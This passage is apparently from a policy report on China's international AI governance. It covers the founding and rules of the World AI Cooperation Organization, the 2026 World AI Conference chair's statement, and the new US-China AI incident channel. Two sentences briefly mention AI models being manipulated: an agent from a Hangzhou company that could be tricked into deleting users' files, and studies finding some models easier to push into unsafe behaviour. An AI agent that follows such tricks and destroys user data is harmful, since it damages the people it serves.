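The UN soon set up both bodies in Point 11, though it was already working on them. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a review from Fudan University in Shanghai, reports that the General Assembly established a 40-member scientific panel and that the Global Dialogue first convened in Geneva in July 2026. All 193 member states were invited to the dialogue, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes as informed by the panel's first report. The panel provides scientific assessments and the dialogue is for policy exchange, but neither is a channel for urgent warnings.

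Yao, who led the Fudan team, thinks global governance has moved from principles to mechanisms, capacity-building and projects since the Action Plan. The review treats security as a "bottom-line issue" and recommends clear red lines. It also finds that security has "relatively weakened in emphasis" internationally, partly because Western governments turned towards competition and investment. Although the review is very favourable to the plan, Yao's summary of what China itself has supplied under it lists open-source models, capacity-building, digital infrastructure, industrial applications and work with multilateral bodies, but not threat information or emergency response.

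The China AI Safety and Development Association is the most likely Chinese participant in technical exchanges. It links existing research institutions and presented itself internationally around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Observers often treat it as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The Action Plan does not mention it, but point 13 describes contact it could maintain, such as comparing methods of testing models for dangerous abilities. Handling incident reports would be harder, because a network of research institutions presumably cannot compel Chinese companies to report, and it would have to pass any urgent foreign warning to CAC or CNCERT. Yao notes that Britain and the United States have both renamed their institutes, which are potential partners for the association, and in Yao's view have moved them towards technical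 standards and risks from international competition.

The Chinese government's next plan for international cooperation, in July 2026, had a different lead author, the National Development and Reform Commission, which is China's main economic planning agency. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the plan covers eight areas, including data, computing power, open-source development, applications and digital talent. The article mentions security only as a quality of the open-source ecosystem that countries should build together. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably" a to-do list for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed on the same day as the 2025 Action Plan.

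## 2026: the World AI Cooperation Organization is founded

In 2023 China supported talks at the UN about a new institution to govern AI. In July 2026 it founded one, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai and, as Caixin Global notes, operates outside the UN system. WAICO's reported functions include sharing best practices, but not telling other members about incidents. That autumn China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents with the United States only.

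### From proposal to signature

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, at the same conference as the Action Plan. Xi promoted it on 1 November at the leaders' meeting of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies, in Gyeongju, South Korea. Brookings reports that the United States skipped that meeting. By June 2026 the Chinese government was "stepping up preparations", according to *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

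Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

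Eight more countries signed at the end of July. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Dominica on 30 July and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July. That brought the number of signatories to 37, and by 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

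The agreement takes effect only after three states have ratified it. China was the first to ratify it, through a 6 November decision by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, its legislature. Three days later, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, still described WAICO as in preparation. The agreement needed two more ratifications, so it was probably not yet in force.

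### What members would do

Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes. Three concern access to AI and cooperation in developing it. The fourth is to address AI's risks collectively while promoting AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.

Article 3 then lists what WAICO will do:

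- match supply and demand for AI among its members;
- cooperate on capacity-building;
- coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and share best practices;
- cooperate on research and open-source development;
- promote global AI governance and convergence with the UN's work;
- work with other international organisations.

The only safety information this list clearly covers is good practice. The list does not mention incident reporting, and it also omits the sharing of threat information, which China had proposed in point 10 of the Action Plan a year earlier.

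WAICO's Council, its decision-making body, can create subsidiary bodies, and the organization's purpose of addressing risks collectively seems broad enough to cover an office that receives warnings. Members could also agree on what counts as an incident as part of their work on common rules and standards. Without a shared definition, reports from 38 countries would be hard to compare. But members would have to negotiate both the office and the definition after joining.

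Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI. Members could discuss a case in which criminals used a model to hack a hospital, but if a foreign intelligence service did it, a member that wanted to avoid the subject could argue that it was not a civilian matter. Accidents with military AI are outside WAICO's remit, although they could quickly bring two states into conflict.

Besides the Council, WAICO will have a Secretariat. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. The scale sorts countries into ten classes, with an extra one for the least developed. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from its projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not distort WAICO's purposes. This safeguard would matter if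 WAICO handled incident reports, because a donor might also have developed a model that failed.

Any state may join with the Council's approval, and a member must give at least a year's notice before leaving.

### How many votes a decision takes

The Council needs two-thirds of all members for a quorum and first seeks consensus. If every effort to reach it fails, two-thirds of the members "present and voting" can decide.

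If WAICO has 29 members, its quorum is 20, because two-thirds of 29 is 19.3. Two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so a decision takes at least 14 votes. If it begins with only three members, the quorum is two, and both must agree, because two-thirds of two is 1.3. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough in the first case and a single vote in the second, but both figures are too low because a fraction of a vote has to be rounded up.

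| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

These numbers assume that everyone present votes. International bodies usually count members who abstain as not voting, and if WAICO does the same, abstentions will lower the number of votes needed. If only two members were present and one abstained, the other could then decide alone.

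Magliveras's broader concern still holds despite the correction, because a Council of three could adopt the rules of procedure and financial regulations that dozens of later members would inherit. China would be one of the three, but under this rule the other two could outvote it. If all 38 founding members attended, China would need 12 allies to block a proposal. A large enough majority could therefore create an incident-reporting office over China's objection, at least on paper.

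### The chair's statement and Xi's speech

The World AI Conference opened the day after the signing and produced a chair's statement that goes further on emergencies than the agreement does. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* gives the full text of its fifteen points. The statement has no signatories, so it does not bind the countries that attended.

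In point 10, the chair asks for "crisis management and emergency response mechanisms on a global scale". This wording is clearly international, whereas the Action Plan had left open whether each country would have its own emergency system or many would share one. However, the point is about misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups, so it does not clearly cover accidents.

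Point 7 covers AI's security risks in general. It asks for "risk warning and emergency response systems", but says nothing about their being global. Two other points take up dangers that the Action Plan did not single out:

- **Frontier models.** Point 8 warns that the most advanced models could threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It asks leading companies to proceed with prudence and build in guardrails.
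- **AI agents.** Point 9 asks for clear limits on what agents may decide and do, and for mechanisms for "behavior tracing and risk alert".

Point 9 describes the Hangzhou company's problem well, since its agent could be tricked into deleting users' files. The company would have a reason to build an alert system, but the chair does not specify who should receive the alerts. The global mechanism in point 10 would apply only if criminals exploited the flaw.

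The chair does not repeat two of the more promising ideas from 2025. One was the call to share threat information. The other was in the Action Plan, which encouraged countries to recognise each other's safety assessments. Point 14 instead asks them to recognise each other's standards, so a regulator in Kenya could accept a Chinese standard without seeing how a particular model had performed.

*New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (Yao, 2026) describes the passages on agents, large models and infrastructure as a move from principles towards "more concrete objects and stages". The objects are more concrete, because the chair refers to particular technologies and industries, but the procedures are not. A government that wanted to join the global mechanism in point 10 would not know which office to contact or what to send it.

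Xi's speech on 17 July was closer to point 7 than to point 10. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he called for "early warning and emergency response systems" and for AI that is "always under human control", but not for a global emergency mechanism. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably a reference to American export controls.

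His specific pledges were about development. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training and seminar programmes and set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and BRICS. It will also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI system that gives early warnings about the weather.

### Talks that include the United States

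The United States has not joined WAICO. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The next day the United States joined China and dozens of other countries in signing the summit's declaration, after refusing to sign the equivalent text in Paris a year earlier. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) describes the declaration's initiatives as voluntary and non-binding, which probably made it easier for the United States to sign.

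APEC includes both countries, and China chaired it in 2026. Eight days after the WAICO signing, the Cyberspace Administration of China hosted an APEC forum on AI in Chengdu. In APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), members encourage each other to exchange best practices on AI infrastructure and on the use of AI in trade and business. They also promise more policy dialogues. The statement does not mention incidents, warnings or emergency response. Either China did not push for the language it had just used in Shanghai, or it could not get all the members to accept it.

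Trump and Xi also discussed AI regulation directly at a summit in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* analysed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for dialogue.

After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and set up "a communication channel for AI-related incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also announced the channel and said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

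None of China's global proposals had explicitly asked governments to contact each other about AI incidents. But Xinhua's announcement is only four sentences long, and it does not define an incident, identify the offices at either end of the channel or set a deadline for using it. It also does not oblige either side to report anything. If a Chinese model failed dangerously in an American bank, Beijing could send a warning through the channel, but the announcement would not require it to.

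The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Those talks could cover some of the military accidents that WAICO excludes, although CBS does not say whether the talks include AI. Analysts quoted in the article saw no major breakthrough at the summit but valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

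According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators argued that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was winning the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai. But Trump and Xi had discussed AI two months before the WAICO signing, which counts against the claim that the Shanghai partnerships helped prompt the talks.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC leaders' meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi said the technology should stay under human control. In the Chinese account of the meeting, both sides pledged more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Washington would talk to Beijing directly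 but still did not want global rules, so American policy had changed less since February than the incident channel might suggest.

### What analysts expect of WAICO

Magliveras thinks WAICO might make law. In Magliveras's view, it could adopt binding principles without a new treaty, and the UN would then find it hard to leave WAICO out of UN discussions. Magliveras also cites Arindrajit Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a May 2026 Carnegie Endowment essay, for the suggestion that China will use WAICO's work to influence debate at the UN.

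WAICO seems more likely to have influence than to make law. Magliveras identifies no article that would make the Council's decisions binding on national regulators, and the functions in Article 3 are mostly about coordination. Magliveras also warns that WAICO's future will be in doubt if few states ratify.

Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 thinks WAICO could be influential without making binding rules, because institutions shape accepted practice by training officials, setting standards and building networks. In CEIAS's collection of expert comments, *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), he expects China to use WAICO to make state control of information seem normal, and sees Serbia's signature as a warning to Europe. But for now he finds China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful".

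Yao sees WAICO as multilateralism that lets countries keep their own models of governance. Yao and Caster disagree mainly about whether that is a good thing. Because *anquan* is such a broad term, their disagreement would matter in practice if WAICO took up incident reporting. If WAICO adopted China's definition of an incident, which includes political content, for everyone, Caster's fear would look justified.

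Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a think tank in Slovakia, describes WAICO as mostly a "container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread through infrastructure and models more than through documents. Yao describes WAICO in much the same way but more favorably, as a standing platform that makes capacity-building permanent.

Blablová's account fits the evidence best. Xi's pledges in July were for training, application centres and weather warnings. In November, after the agreement with Washington on an incident channel, Guo still said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

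At a discussion that Brookings helped to run on 23 July, speakers called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They have a point on safety. Their complaint that few African countries had taken part is less convincing, because South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia and Cameroon were among the original 29, and Togo, Sudan and Tanzania signed the following week.

Participants in the same discussion doubted that the UN would achieve much on AI unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That problem is likely to grow. In the CEIAS collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that China wants such models to become the global default, especially in developing countries, even though giving them away leaves Chinese companies little profit.

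Blablová adds that some studies found leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, and thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing.
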